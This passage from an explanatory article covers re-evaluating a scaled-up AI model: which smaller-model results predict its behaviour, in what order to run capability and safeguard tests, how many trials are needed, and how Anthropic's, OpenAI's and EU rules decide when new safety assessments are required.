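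If the outputs differ, the user can keep the test questions, the scoring code and the pass marks. The old results become forecasts, and some are much better than others:

| Result for the smaller model | Value as a forecast for the larger one |
|---|---|
| Average loss | Good if there is a fitted scaling law and the data and training method are unchanged |
| Average over many benchmarks | Fair, under the same conditions |
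| High score on one task | Fair for the score, poor for individual questions |
| Score near zero or near chance | Poor, because the ability may be about to appear |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Poor, because later training can change it |

It helps to write down the forecasts before testing the larger model. Areas where the results are far from the forecasts are worth testing further, because there the smaller model predicts the larger one poorly.

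The quickest measurement is the loss on a sample of the user's own text. It reveals serious faults, such as a damaged file or a missing normalisation correction, but the other tests are still needed even when the result is good.

After that, the user should test whatever the smaller model could not do, if anyone was relying on that inability. For example, a company might have given a model access to its network because the model could not find security flaws. An inability is the result least likely to carry over to a larger model, because an ability that is steadily improving can still score near zero under strict scoring. In the 20-token example, raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the success rate from 1% to 36%. The tests should therefore give partial credit and let the model write out its steps, use its tools and make several attempts.

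The next tests cover refusals and other safeguards, because the larger model may decode disguised requests that the smaller one could not. It makes sense to run these tests before the ordinary ones, since a serious failure could rule out using the model.

Then the user can rerun the tasks the smaller model did well and compare the two models' answers question by question. In the earlier example, a five-point gain hid 30 new mistakes, which could all involve the same type of customer or document. Long tasks are best left until last because they take the most time, but the pruned models showed that short questions can't replace them.

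The number of trials limits what these tests can establish. If a model makes a certain mistake 1% of the time, it has a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without making it. So 300 trials without the mistake are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%, but about 3,000 are needed for the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

### What triggers new tests under current rules

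The largest developers' own safety rules mostly depend on what a model can do, not on how many nodes or layers it has.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, sets no trigger for these analyses based on compute or architecture. The need for one depends on a model's capabilities and risks, whether those come from extra layers or better training.

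OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a danger threshold its existing safeguards do not cover. Examples include every new frontier model it plans to release, major new agents, and existing models when it adds features or publishes their weights. Smaller updates count if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

A footnote is more lenient towards models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from one that was below the "High" threshold. (Distilling means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another, and quantising means storing the weights with fewer digits.) These ordinarily need no additional safeguards unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain. The footnote does not list enlarged models.

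Those rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company based this classification on further evidence and tests of what the model could do, not on its size.

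The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Doubling the weights and using the same data raises the total to about 1.3 × 10^25, above the threshold. Copying nodes into a trained model adds almost nothing to the total until the developer trains the model further.

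The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of complying with the Act, calls for a full risk assessment before release and lighter tests during development. Developers choose when to run the lighter tests, and can base the timing on training compute, stage of development or who has access. They must also update their report on a model if they have reason to think its safety case no longer holds, for example because its abilities have changed materially. Architecture matters in one provision, which lets a developer do less for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, unless a known difference in architecture could foreseeably increase the risk.

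| Rules | Capability | Compute | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Main trigger | Not a trigger | Not a trigger |
| OpenAI | Main trigger, along with new releases and changes in use | Not a trigger | Not a trigger |
| EU Act and code | Can require an updated report | Decides which models are presumed risky, and can set test points | Can rule out lighter treatment |

Anthropic's rules once relied more on predicting larger models' behaviour from smaller ones. Its original policy required tests to leave a safety buffer, so that they would give warning before a model with six times the effective compute became dangerous. In October 2024, the company acknowledged that some of its tests had not been designed to establish this buffer. It explained, in a statement still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently. It thought the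 risk was small because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

Forecasts still have a role in the current policy. One of its thresholds is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress in AI abilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.
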